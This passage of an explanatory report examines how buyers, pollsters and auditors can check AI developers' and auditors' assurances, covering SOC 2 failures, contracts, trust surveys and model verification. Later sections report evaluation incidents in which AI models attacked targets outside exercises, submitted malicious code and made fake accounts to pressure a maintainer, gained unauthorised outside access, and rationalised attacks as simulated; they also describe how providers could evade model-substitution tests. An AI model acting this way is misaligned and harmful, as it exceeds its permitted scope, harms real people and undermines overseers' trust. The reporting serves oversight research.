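The company had also been a careless buyer. Delve first asked for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000, with a second certification and a 200-hour penetration test included. Even if the full $6,000 had gone to the testers, they would have earned only $30 an hour. DeepDelver admits to ignoring such warning signs because well-known start-ups used Delve, and later to adopting security policies that the company knew to be inaccurate. These professionals relied on reputation, as did the smart home owners who trusted familiar brands.

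Delve's software also answered about 70 per cent of a customer's security questionnaire on the company's behalf, drawing partly on those inaccurate policies. The customer would therefore have received answers and policies that agreed with each other. Asking a supplier for more documents adds little if they all come from the same source.

### Checking the auditor

A buyer who reads one SOC 2 report has almost no chance of noticing that its conclusions are copied. The statement that no customer left in three months looks ordinary unless the reader can compare it with 258 identical ones. The detection probability *d* from the earlier calculation is therefore very low for each buyer and very high for anyone who can compare reports. Suppliers usually share these reports in confidence, so buyers can't easily compare them.

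Peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other accountants' work, are best placed to compare SOC 2 audits. In May 2026 the AICPA told them that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). Where they see signs of elevated risk, they may select several engagements, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Work that is not designed around the client's own risks fails to meet professional standards. The guidance does not name Delve, but under it a firm could not defend identical tests by pointing to a common template.

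The AICPA has also warned auditors that a contract with a software vendor can threaten their independence if it limits their ability to set the scope of the work, obtain evidence or report problems (Journal of Accountancy, *SOC Engagements*, 2026). This is a second conflict of interest, after the one in Gujarat. An auditor who gets most of their clients through one software company may worry more about pleasing that company than about pleasing any single client.

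Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) describes a free AICPA database where anyone can look up an audit firm's peer review status and the date of its last review. The check takes minutes, but a new firm can sell reports for a while before its first review, according to Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. Plante Moran sells audits and Lema sells supplier-risk software, so both benefit when buyers worry about cheap auditors, though that doesn't make their advice wrong. If few buyers use the database, the reason can't be the money or time it takes.

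### Contracts for AI systems

Companies that buy access to an AI model get firmer promises about their data than about the model. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised not to train models on customers' content by default. OpenAI also warranted that its services would materially match their documentation. Otherwise, both companies supplied their services "as is", with no warranty that the model's answers would be accurate, and left customers to judge whether those answers suited their purpose.

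Both also generally limited their liability to roughly what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. A company that spent $50,000 a year on a model and lost $5 million because of it could normally recover at most 1 per cent of the loss, even if it proved a breach. There are exceptions, notably for some copyright claims. The limit reduces the part of the vendor's cost of being caught, *F*, that comes from customers' lawsuits, but it doesn't cover regulators' fines or lost business.

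The disclaimers show which claims the developers were willing to back with money, but they aren't evidence that the developers doubt their own safety claims, because sellers of ordinary software use similar ones. A statement to a journalist that outsiders tested a model is not a warranty, and business contracts usually exclude promises made outside the written agreement. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. By September 2026, for example, Anthropic had a separate data arrangement for enterprise users of Fable 5.

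A SOC 2 report on an AI developer has the same bias towards data. It can cover who has access to customers' conversations and whether the company follows its deletion procedures. Customers cannot check either from outside, so the report gives organisations a real advantage over consumers. But an auditor can find all these controls in order at a company whose model gives dangerous advice, because the controls concern the company's systems and not the model's behaviour.

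To learn how a model behaves, a buyer has to examine the model itself. More organisations seem to be checking AI tools in some way. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026*, 64 per cent of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. But such a process might consist of a questionnaire and a SOC 2 report, so the figure does not show how many buyers tested a model themselves.

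Testing is most practical for ordinary reliability. An insurer that wants a model to sort claims can run it on 300 old claims whose correct treatment it knows. If the model makes no mistakes and the sample is representative, the insurer can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. That may be good enough for sorting claims. The insurer would need about 300,000 tests without a serious failure to show with the same confidence that the model causes one less than once in 100,000 uses, and it would need a way to recognise a failure in each test. Even then, it would learn little about how well the safeguards withstand people who deliberately try to defeat them, since those people don't behave like a random sample of customers. The insurer might also have to repeat the tests when the developer updates the model.

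Professional buyers can verify how well a model does their own work, and an honest auditor can tell them something about data handling. But they are not much better able than consumers to check safeguards against misuse, and they too may bear little of the harm if those safeguards fail.

Accountants have started to address this gap. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company had introduced a certification of AI systems and agents, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks. The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and will take comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). Whether buyers learn more from an AI certificate than from a SOC 2 report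 will depend partly on who selects and pays the examiner, and on whether anyone repeats a sample of the tests, as the second team did at the plants in Gujarat.

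## Opinion surveys on AI use and trust in developers

The smart home owners whom Zheng and colleagues interviewed mostly trusted the companies that made their devices. If AI users are like them, polls should find widespread trust in AI developers, at least among users, but American polls mostly find widespread distrust. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the interviewers asked owners about the makers of their own devices, while pollsters usually ask about AI companies in general.

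### More use without more confidence

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February. Forty-nine per cent used chatbots, and 24 per cent used them daily. Yet 59 per cent had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Seventy-one per cent expected AI to make their personal information less secure, and only 3 per cent expected AI to make it more secure.

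In 2024, when a third of adults used chatbots, the share without confidence in the companies was also 59 per cent. Millions of people therefore started using chatbots while overall confidence in their developers did not change. New users might have gained confidence while other people lost it, which would not show in the totals.

The headline figures don't show that users generally distrust the companies. If 49 per cent of adults use chatbots and 59 per cent lack confidence in the companies, as few as 8 per cent of adults could be in both groups. The evidence on personal information is stronger, because at least 20 per cent of adults, or about two in five users, must both use chatbots and expect their information to become less secure.

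Anthropic sponsored the largest of these surveys, in which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported that 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 43 per cent for independent experts and 20 per cent for the federal government. The figure for AI companies was the lowest for any institution in the survey. This result is unflattering to Anthropic's own industry, but it also suits the company's proposal for mandatory independent testing. The question was about authority to make decisions, so someone could believe that a company reports its safety tests honestly and still not want it to decide how everyone else uses AI.

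In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. "Businesses" could include a bank or a supermarket, so this only loosely measures trust in developers. A CNN poll came closer to measuring what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence. According to Good Morning America, 69 per cent of its respondents had little or no trust in AI developers to act in their users' best interests.

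Some of this distrust has little to do with AI. In June 2026, Gallup (2026) found that 20 per cent of Americans had confidence in large technology companies and 17 per cent in big business. People with no confidence in big business still regularly buy from it.

### What each question measures

A student might trust ChatGPT's explanation of photosynthesis, like the product, distrust OpenAI and have no opinion about OpenAI's safety tests. Pollsters can report any of these attitudes as "trust in AI".

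Some survey questions measure trust in AI's answers. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 45 per cent of 1,690 American adults agreed that they trusted AI tools to give them accurate information. BusinessGhana's *As more Americans adopt AI tools* describes a Quinnipiac University poll in which 76 per cent said they trusted AI rarely or only sometimes. "Sometimes" may be the most sensible answer, since a chatbot can be reliable on one subject and poor on another. That answer need not imply doubt about the developer.

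The polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust particular brands to do the right thing. Its net trust score is the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) gives ChatGPT a score of +18 in the United States. OpenAI scored only +9, with 32 per cent trusting it and 23 per cent distrusting it, so people seem to trust the product more than its maker. Another 44 per cent had no opinion of OpenAI, and 73 per cent had none of Anthropic. We would expect this if much of people's trust in chatbots is the unquestioning kind Nguyen describes, which requires no opinion of the company.

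AI companies as a group scored much lower, at −14, when Morning Consult asked whom people trusted to use AI responsibly. That question differs from the one about brands, so the −14 and +18 scores are only roughly comparable.

The polls offer less evidence that people believe developers' assurances. The closest item is in the same Morning Consult survey, where 13 per cent agreed that AI companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks. Thirty-three per cent agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about risk, so more than half agreed with neither statement. The 13 per cent partly reflects how seldom people agreed with anything positive about the companies. The most popular positive statement, that they make information easier to access, got 31 per cent.

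Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a survey taken during a public dispute between the US government and Anthropic over the safety of a new model. Asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?", 30 per cent of respondents chose the government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they were not familiar enough with the situation. Party loyalty probably affected the answers, since Republicans preferred the government by 38 per cent to 9. Respondents also could not choose an independent evaluator, although independent experts were the most trusted group in Anthropic's survey. Someone who thinks the government is the better judge may still believe what Anthropic says about its tests.

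| Source | What people were asked about | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Whether AI tools give accurate information | 45% trust them | Trust in answers |
| Laughlin | Whether ChatGPT will do the right thing | Net +18 | Trust in a product |
| Laughlin | Whether OpenAI will do the right thing | Net +9 | Trust in a company |
| Pew Research Center | Whether US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence | Trust in an industry |
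| Gallup | Whether businesses will use AI responsibly | 27% trust them | Trust in businesses generally |
| Anthropic | Whether AI companies should make decisions about AI | 15% trust them | Trust in an industry's authority |
| Laughlin | Whether AI companies are upfront about risks | 13% agree | Belief in the industry's candour |
| Verasight | Who can better determine whether a model is safe | Government 30%, Anthropic 14% | Choice of judge for a safety claim |

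None of these questions measured whether people believed a specific assurance, such as a promise to delete conversations after 30 days.

The polls show more clearly that people want testing and disclosure instead of assurances. Verasight found that 89 per cent of respondents supported requiring AI companies to submit their most powerful systems to independent evaluators before deployment, and the same share supported requiring them to publish safety test results. The questions mentioned no costs or delays and had no neutral option, so the results probably overstate how strongly people feel. People who want somebody competent to check may still never check anything themselves.

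### Users and non-users

People who use AI more are less pessimistic about it, but they are just as likely to expect it to harm privacy. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. In the survey, non-users were people who had not used AI in the past month, and heavy users were those who had used it many times or almost every day.

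| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Very negative for privacy and data security | 51% | 46% | 39% |

The survey included only 253 non-users, so it could have missed a difference of several points on privacy. But it rules out the idea that heavy users keep using AI because they see no threat to privacy. They may think the threat is milder, since fewer of them expected a very negative effect.

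Heavy users also trust AI companies more than other people do. Anthropic found that the roughly 6 per cent of Americans who used AI every day for both work and personal life had more trust in every institution in the survey, including AI companies. Yet 74 per cent of them wanted the government involved in AI, about the same as the 71 per cent of all respondents. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), daily users preferred an AI company chief executive's judgement on regulation to that of their member of Congress, by 44 per cent to 34. Adults overall preferred their member of Congress, by 34 per cent to 26. Because Congress is deeply unpopular, the daily users' preference is only weak evidence that they trust the chief executive.

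The gap between users and non-users is widest for trust in answers. Digital Health Insights reported that 69 per cent of people who had used AI for physical health trusted its answers about physical health, compared with about 18 per cent of people who had not. Good experiences may have built that trust, or people who already trusted AI may have been more willing to try it. Anthropic's heaviest users were disproportionately young, male and keen on new technology, so they probably differed from other people before they started using chatbots.

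Age groups that use AI more do not necessarily trust it more. Pew found that adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. In Gallup's survey, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year.

### Higher trust outside the United States

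Americans' trust in AI is a poor guide to trust in the rest of the world. In Morning Consult's ranking of 28 countries by net trust in ChatGPT, the United States came 21st. Nigeria scored +80 and India +73, while Britain scored +11 and Canada +3.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) summarises two other international surveys. The research company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in 2025, and 48 per cent trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. This question is closer to an assurance about data than most questions in the American surveys.

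The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries. Fifty-eight per cent of employees regularly or semi-regularly used AI at work, and 53 per cent trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80 per cent used it regularly and trust was similarly high. In most North American and European countries, about half used it and 40 to 48 per cent trusted it. The researchers asked whether people would rely on AI's output in decisions and share the information it needed. Like Mayer and colleagues, they treated trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, but to a tool. An employee may accept that vulnerability because her employer chose the tool, without having any opinion of the developer.

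Online surveys can overrepresent young, urban and educated people in emerging economies, as the Nigerian sample did. Even so, trust differs enough between countries that studies could find trusting users in Lagos or Delhi and suspicious ones in Ohio without contradicting each other.

### Checking an answer and checking an assurance

Estimates of how often people check chatbots' answers vary widely, and the best figures concern health. According to TribLive, a survey by KFF, a health research organisation, found that 58 per cent of adults who had used AI for advice on physical health followed up with a professional, as did 42 per cent of those who had used it for mental health. EMARKETER's *Consumer use of AI for health questions doubles* gives similar numbers, with 42 per cent searching for more information to verify the chatbot's response and 40 per cent consulting a healthcare provider.

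A survey by Merck Manuals produced a far higher figure. Nine in ten patients who used AI said they took steps to verify its health information, according to TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources*. Merck Manuals has an interest in this result because it publishes medical reference works that patients might use to check AI answers. Someone who has looked something up only once may also truthfully say that they verify answers. Visiting a doctor isn't always verification, because a patient may simply need treatment.

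Many people who use chatbots for health see reasons to check the answers. In a Pew survey that Healthcare Dive described in April, only 18 per cent rated the chatbots' health information as extremely or very accurate, but nearly half found chatbots very convenient. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 34 per cent of adults used chatbots for health and that 95 per cent of those users found the information at least somewhat helpful. They did not report how often users checked it. Users can find an answer helpful because it is quick and clear, without knowing whether it is correct.

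A user can check every answer a chatbot gives and still take the developer's assurances on trust. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, then confirms the answer with her pharmacist. She still doesn't know whether the company will delete the conversation, whether the model would help a stranger make a poison, or whether the company ran the safety tests it described.

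One user's checks of a chatbot's answers are weak evidence even about an assurance of accuracy. If she checks ten representative answers and finds no mistakes, the chatbot's error rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. So surveys that show frequent checking don't contradict the prediction that few people will verify developers' assurances. A run of correct answers may even make users less curious about the assurances, by convincing them that the company is careful in general.

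### Confiding in a chatbot despite doubts

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Eighty-two per cent considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Asked whether they agreed that these conversations would stay private, respondents averaged 40 on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 100 (strong agreement), which indicates mild doubt. Yet 47 per cent discussed health with ChatGPT, 35 per cent personal finances and about 27 per cent their mental health.

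These groups may not fully overlap, though at least 29 per cent must have both called such conversations sensitive and discussed health. The sample also had higher proportions of men, Democrats and graduates than the general population. KFF (2026) provides more direct evidence because it asked the same people about sharing medical information and about privacy. It found that 41 per cent of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results, and 65 per cent of those who had done so were still concerned about its privacy.

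Participants in Tran and colleagues' study would let a chatbot use their past conversations in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month, but on average they refused to give it access to their email or devices. The offer was hypothetical, and real customers might accept it.

Each participant also judged 30 short scenarios in which a company had passed on their conversations. The type of recipient (a hospital, a technology company or a government agency) had no detectable effect on how appropriate they found this. They found it less appropriate if nobody had told them about the data collection or if the data still identified them, but only by about four points out of 100 at most. If real users think the same way, a promise to anonymise data may reassure them more than a trustworthy recipient would.

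### Why people use what they distrust

Resignation is one possible explanation, and device owners and chatbot users often expressed it in interviews. Some people also have few alternatives. KFF found that one in five people who used AI for health advice said difficulty affording care was a major reason, as did about a third of those with incomes below $40,000. But resignation does not easily explain why so many people took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026, since they had managed without them before and half of American adults still do. It also does not fit the fact that Tran and colleagues' participants refused to hand over their email, because people who had given up on privacy would have little reason to refuse.

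People may instead judge that the risk to themselves is small. In Pew's survey, 40 per cent expected AI to harm society over the next 20 years, but only 31 per cent expected it to harm them personally. Similarly, Morning Consult found that people, on balance, expected AI to improve their daily lives but damage democracy. A person who distrusts AI companies because of elections or jobs would gain almost no protection by giving up her own chatbot. However, the 71 per cent in Pew's survey expected their own information to become less secure. Those who use chatbots anyway must expect some harm but consider it tolerable.

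Users might also trust their own provider while distrusting the industry. Morning Consult's positive score for ChatGPT and negative score for AI companies suggest this, as do the interviewees who chose Claude because of Anthropic's privacy terms. But the scores come from adults in general, most of whom don't use any given chatbot, and Morning Consult asked different questions about brands than about companies. Tran and colleagues' survey is evidence against this explanation, because the participants who expressed doubts were ChatGPT users answering partly about ChatGPT.

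The best explanation is probably that users expect little harm to themselves. This fits the growth in use and the answers of heavy users in Annenberg's survey, who expected harm to privacy as often as non-users but less often expected it to be severe. The explanation is tentative, because users who trusted their own provider might give the same answers.

To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask users about the provider they use most, by name, and about one specific assurance. They would also have to ask how much harm users personally expect, offer them an easy protection that clearly works, and observe what they do after a breach.

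| | Resignation | Small personal risk | Trust in own provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the provider's promise to delete data | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Expects serious personal harm from using it | Often | No | No |
| Accepts an easy protection that works | Yes | Often doesn't bother | Often sees no need |
| Learns that the provider broke its promise | Carries on | Carries on unless the harm looks serious | Feels betrayed and may leave |

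Many people will fit more than one column, and some who say they would leave will stay. Researchers therefore need to follow the same users over time and record what they do. Annenberg already has a suitable panel of 1,241 people who answered both its spring and summer surveys. If it had asked them in spring whether they believed their provider's promises, and a breach had occurred before the summer survey, researchers could have distinguished the people who changed their minds from those who had never believed the promises.

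## What outsiders can check about deployed AI systems

In Verasight's poll, nearly nine in ten Americans wanted independent evaluators to examine the most powerful AI systems before release. How much evaluators can learn depends on which assurance they are checking and how much the developer shows them. An outsider with a laptop can find out whether a home camera encrypts its video. Outsiders can also question a chatbot, but they cannot look inside the servers that run it.

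The table compares a camera maker's promise of encryption with the four kinds of AI assurance. The last column is for an auditor who has the company's permission to see its private systems and records and interview its staff.

| Assurance | What a user can test | What an outside researcher can test | What an auditor with inside access can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A home camera encrypts its video | Whether its traffic looks encrypted, with free software | The same, plus where the data goes and whether the encryption is weak | What the company does with the video on its servers |
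| AI: handling of users' data | Almost nothing | Whether the company's policies are clear and consistent | Storage, backups, access logs and deletion records |
| AI: which model answers and how it behaves | The answers she receives | Whether a large sample of answers fits the advertised model | Whether the model in use is the one the company tested |
| AI: safeguards against misuse | Whether the model refuses a particular request | Whether a determined attack succeeds | What the model does with safeguards switched off |
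| AI: internal testing and governance | Nothing beyond what the company publishes | Whether published documents match the company's commitments | Whether tests give the same results again and staff follow the rules |

### Data on the company's servers

Capturing a smart camera's network traffic can show its owner what the device sends, which she may not know. It can't show a chatbot user what the company did with her messages after receiving them. She needs to know this more than what was sent, which she already knows because she typed it.

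Researchers have therefore studied what the companies disclose. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates had nearly 90 per cent of the American chatbot market. They read each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links to related documents, and opened new accounts to collect the policies shown at sign-up. They coded the documents by hand, mainly against the principles of California's privacy law.

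All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. Four appeared to include children's chats. Most let users opt out, but others offered no way to do so. King and colleagues wrote "appear" because the policies often left out essential information. OpenAI spread its rules over at least six documents, so a user who wanted to read them might have missed some.

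This kind of study shows what companies allow themselves to do, but not whether they honour an opt-out or delete a chat on time. Occasionally, evidence of what companies actually do becomes public. OpenAI let search engines index conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, then removed the feature after a public backlash. King and colleagues found that Amazon also made shared chats from its Nova chatbot available to search engines, with the user's name removed.

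A researcher could plant an invented phrase in her own chats and see whether a later model repeats it. If it does, the company probably trained on her chats. She would learn little from a model that didn't repeat the phrase, because a model can learn from a text without being able to repeat it. Californians also have a legal right to know what information a company has collected about them, but they have to rely on the company's own account.

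An auditor inside the company could choose a sample of deleted conversations and search the servers for them. The search would have to include backups, since Amazon kept copies of Alexa users' location data in secondary storage after the users had asked Amazon to delete the data.

### Whether the advertised model is answering

A company that sells access to an expensive model can save money by secretly running a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compared ways a customer might detect this. The simplest is to ask the model its name, but the answer can be wrong, and the operator can dictate it. Researchers can also look for the model's typical style, measure its scores on standard tests, or compare many of its answers with those of the real model. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each word, which allows more precise identification.

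The same study considered how a dishonest provider could evade these tests. The provider could run a compressed version of the right model, switch models for only some requests, use the right model whenever a question seems to come from a standard test, or stop reporting probabilities. Methods that use only the text of the answers are weak against subtle evasion. Outsiders usually get only the text, according to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), and they often cannot control the settings either.

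Occasional switching between models is especially hard to catch. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 2 per cent of requests, a tester who sends 50 requests has a 36 per cent chance of never reaching it. She needs 149 requests for a 95 per cent chance of reaching it at least once, and she still has to recognise its answer among the others.

Honest providers make the test even harder because they choose how random the model's word choices are, add their own instructions and run different software, usually without documenting any of it. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that a tester who compares a service with a single reference copy will confuse these legitimate choices with substitution, and could therefore accuse an honest company.

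The *API-TAIL* test is designed to allow for such differences, but the tester needs the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Outsiders can therefore use it to check companies that host models with public weights. For a closed model such as Fable 5, they have no copy to compare. They can detect that the service has changed since last month, but not whether it was running the advertised model to begin with.

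The most worrying results concern unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 resellers, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and audited three of them against the official services. The three often behaved differently from the official models, and tests at some access points suggested that a different model was answering. This is not evidence against the developers, since customers reached the models through the resellers. But even researchers, who are expected to check their instruments, used these services.

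Outsiders who study a system's answers can also find that something is wrong without learning why. A programmer who ran into Fable 5's original hidden limits on AI development might have noticed worse answers, but the reason was in the company's system card. An auditor with inside access could examine the rules that determine which model handles each request.

### Safeguards that nobody can prove complete

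A single successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, even if many earlier attacks didn't work. For example, the bug bounty for Fable 5 ran for more than 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test.

Safeguards that withstood those 1,000 hours of testing could still fail many times. If successful attacks occur at random and at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that they occur less than about once in 330 hours of effort. Criminals who spent 100,000 hours on the same safeguards could therefore still succeed up to about 300 times. They might succeed more often if they were more skilled than the testers, or if they shared a method as soon as one of them found it.

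Nobody can prove that a camera or an AI system has no undiscovered weaknesses. But a promise to encrypt video is easier to check than a promise to stop misuse, because it is much narrower. A tester can inspect the video stream to see whether it is encrypted. A safeguard against misuse has to recognise dangerous requests in any language and any disguise, including requests that may be split across many harmless-looking conversations.

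Evaluators with inside access can also switch off a model's safeguards to learn what would happen if they failed. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes such a test, run before OpenAI released the model. The institute gave Astra a cybersecurity exercise and turned off the classifiers that normally block attacks. Another AI model simulated the computer systems around it, so Astra could not reach a real target. Astra attacked simulated targets outside the exercise more often than two earlier OpenAI models had.

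Ordinary customers cannot switch off the classifiers, so they could not have run this test. They also can't tell from the result how often Astra would attack anyone in normal use, when the classifiers are on. British taxpayers fund the institute, which removes one conflict of interest, but developers take part in this kind of testing voluntarily and could stop.

### Scoring what companies publish

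Outsiders cannot watch a company decide whether to release a model. They can compare what it publishes with what it promised to do.

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed scheme based on the commitments to score what companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent, with an average of about half. Scoring required interpreting vague wording, and the White House had created no way of monitoring whether companies kept their commitments. More than two years after the commitments were made, much of what the companies had done was still unclear from public information.

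A low score can mean that a company broke a commitment or that it kept the commitment without publishing evidence. This ambiguity matters most for security, where a company may have good reason not to describe its defences. A company could also get a high score by making false statements, because the researchers scored disclosures and could not inspect the company.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) has a similar limitation. The index scores developers on 100 indicators of how openly they describe their models, including the data, labour and computing power used to build them. For the first edition, in 2023, researchers compiled public information on ten companies and let each dispute its scores. For the second, in 2024, 14 companies submitted reports, and some disclosed information for the first time.

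The average score then fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall does not measure exactly how much less the same firms disclosed. But it shows that an index can prompt companies to publish more one year without ensuring that they continue.

These scores are still useful to someone planning a check. Another laboratory can try to repeat a company's test only if the company has published the details, not just the fact that it tested the model.

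### When the developer is mistaken too

A camera company can check its own assurances more fully than an AI developer can. Its engineers can read the code that encrypts the video and confirm that it runs. AI developers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they observe it in a limited number of situations and infer how it will behave in others. A developer's promise that its model stays within its instructions can therefore be sincere but wrong.

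An accident in July 2026 shows how far a model's behaviour can depart from what testers intend. UK AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Internet access was on, as was standard practice at the institute at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into Fable 5 were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

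The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no real-world harm. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute also said that the test did not reflect commercial use of the model, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. The rate of nine runs in 43 is therefore not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour. The incident also does not prove a particular assurance false, since Anthropic had already reported that Fable 5, a closely related model, sometimes took reckless actions. But a company that relied on tests of ordinary use would have had little warning of such behaviour.

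In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulations. The model often gave invalid justifications for thinking that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A developer therefore can't find out how a model will act simply by asking it. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic.

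Developers try to prevent such behaviour through alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as they intend. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence that alignment has failed, even if the model reasons that it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well in one kind of test may still behave badly in another. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a model passed its tests, while most listeners wrongly conclude that it will behave well in other situations too.

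Developers can also be mistaken about events that have already happened. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff came across those transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious.

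The July disclosure was incomplete, though there is no sign that Anthropic meant to hide anything. Preparing for an outside check exposed the gap before METR had examined the transcripts. The final result also depends partly on how well Claude can recognise misconduct by other versions of Claude. This is awkward for the company, but few human teams could read 9.2 million transcripts.

The four incidents also had a much more ordinary cause. The testers told Claude that it had no internet access, but someone had mistakenly configured the system to allow it. Device makers make this kind of mistake too, as Amazon did when it wrongly recorded the fault in its location data as corrected. Staff could have found either mistake by checking a setting or searching a disk, but a developer can't find out that way how its model will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

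### Many users and open models

AI is easier to check than home devices in some respects. Chatbot users read the answers they get, and King and colleagues note that ChatGPT alone had 700 million users by August 2025. Few camera owners ever look at their devices' network traffic. A researcher can also send a chatbot thousands of questions without buying any hardware.

Users' reports matter most for rare failures. Suppose people hold a billion conversations with a model in a week, and it makes a certain dangerous mistake once in a million conversations. A developer that runs 1,000 tests has about a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing the mistake, while users will encounter it about 1,000 times that week. If even a few recognise it and publish reports, the public may learn of a fault that the developer's tests missed.

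Users can recognise only some failures. Someone who asks a chatbot to be ruder will notice a rude answer, but someone given a subtly wrong dose of medicine may not realise it. A criminal who finds a way past the safeguards has a strong reason not to report it. Conversations are also private, so users who encounter the same fault may each think it is an isolated mistake. Researchers who deliberately attack a model may worry about legal action, so some proposals include a "safe harbour" to protect research done in good faith.

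Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow much closer examination. A researcher can study the model's internal workings, run it as often as she likes and keep a copy that the developer cannot change. A user with a powerful enough computer can run the model offline, so the developer never receives her conversations and she doesn't have to rely on a promise about how they are handled.

But full access to a model's weights is not enough to establish how it will behave, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way an engineer reads encryption code. Publishing the weights also weakens one of the four assurances, since anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards against misuse. And most people use an open model through a company that hosts it, which again raises the questions of who keeps the data and which model is answering.

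The opposing case, that outsiders can check developers' assurances, is strong for common, visible behaviour and for open models that people run themselves, but weak for data deletion, internal governance and rare misuse, where many users together see no more than one user does.

### Auditors with inside access

In 2020 Miles Brundage and dozens of co-authors argued in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that published principles were not enough and that AI developers should make claims others could verify. They proposed third-party audits, exercises in which people attack a system to find its faults, rewards for reporting bias and safety problems, and better records of how developers build systems. Attack exercises and bug bounties have since become familiar, while audits have developed more slowly.

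*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes outside evaluation of AI systems as it stood in December 2025. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Companies sometimes mentioned evaluators without naming them, and hired them under confidential contracts. Each assessment covered a system at one point in time, and companies often updated the system without giving evaluators access to assess the new risks. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

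The paper proposes auditing the whole company instead of one model, because an audit can be right about what it examined and still mislead. An auditor might examine the public model and miss a riskier one that staff use internally. A company might change a filter a week after the audit. Safe components can become dangerous in combination, and a company can secure its public service but poorly protect the servers that hold the model's weights.

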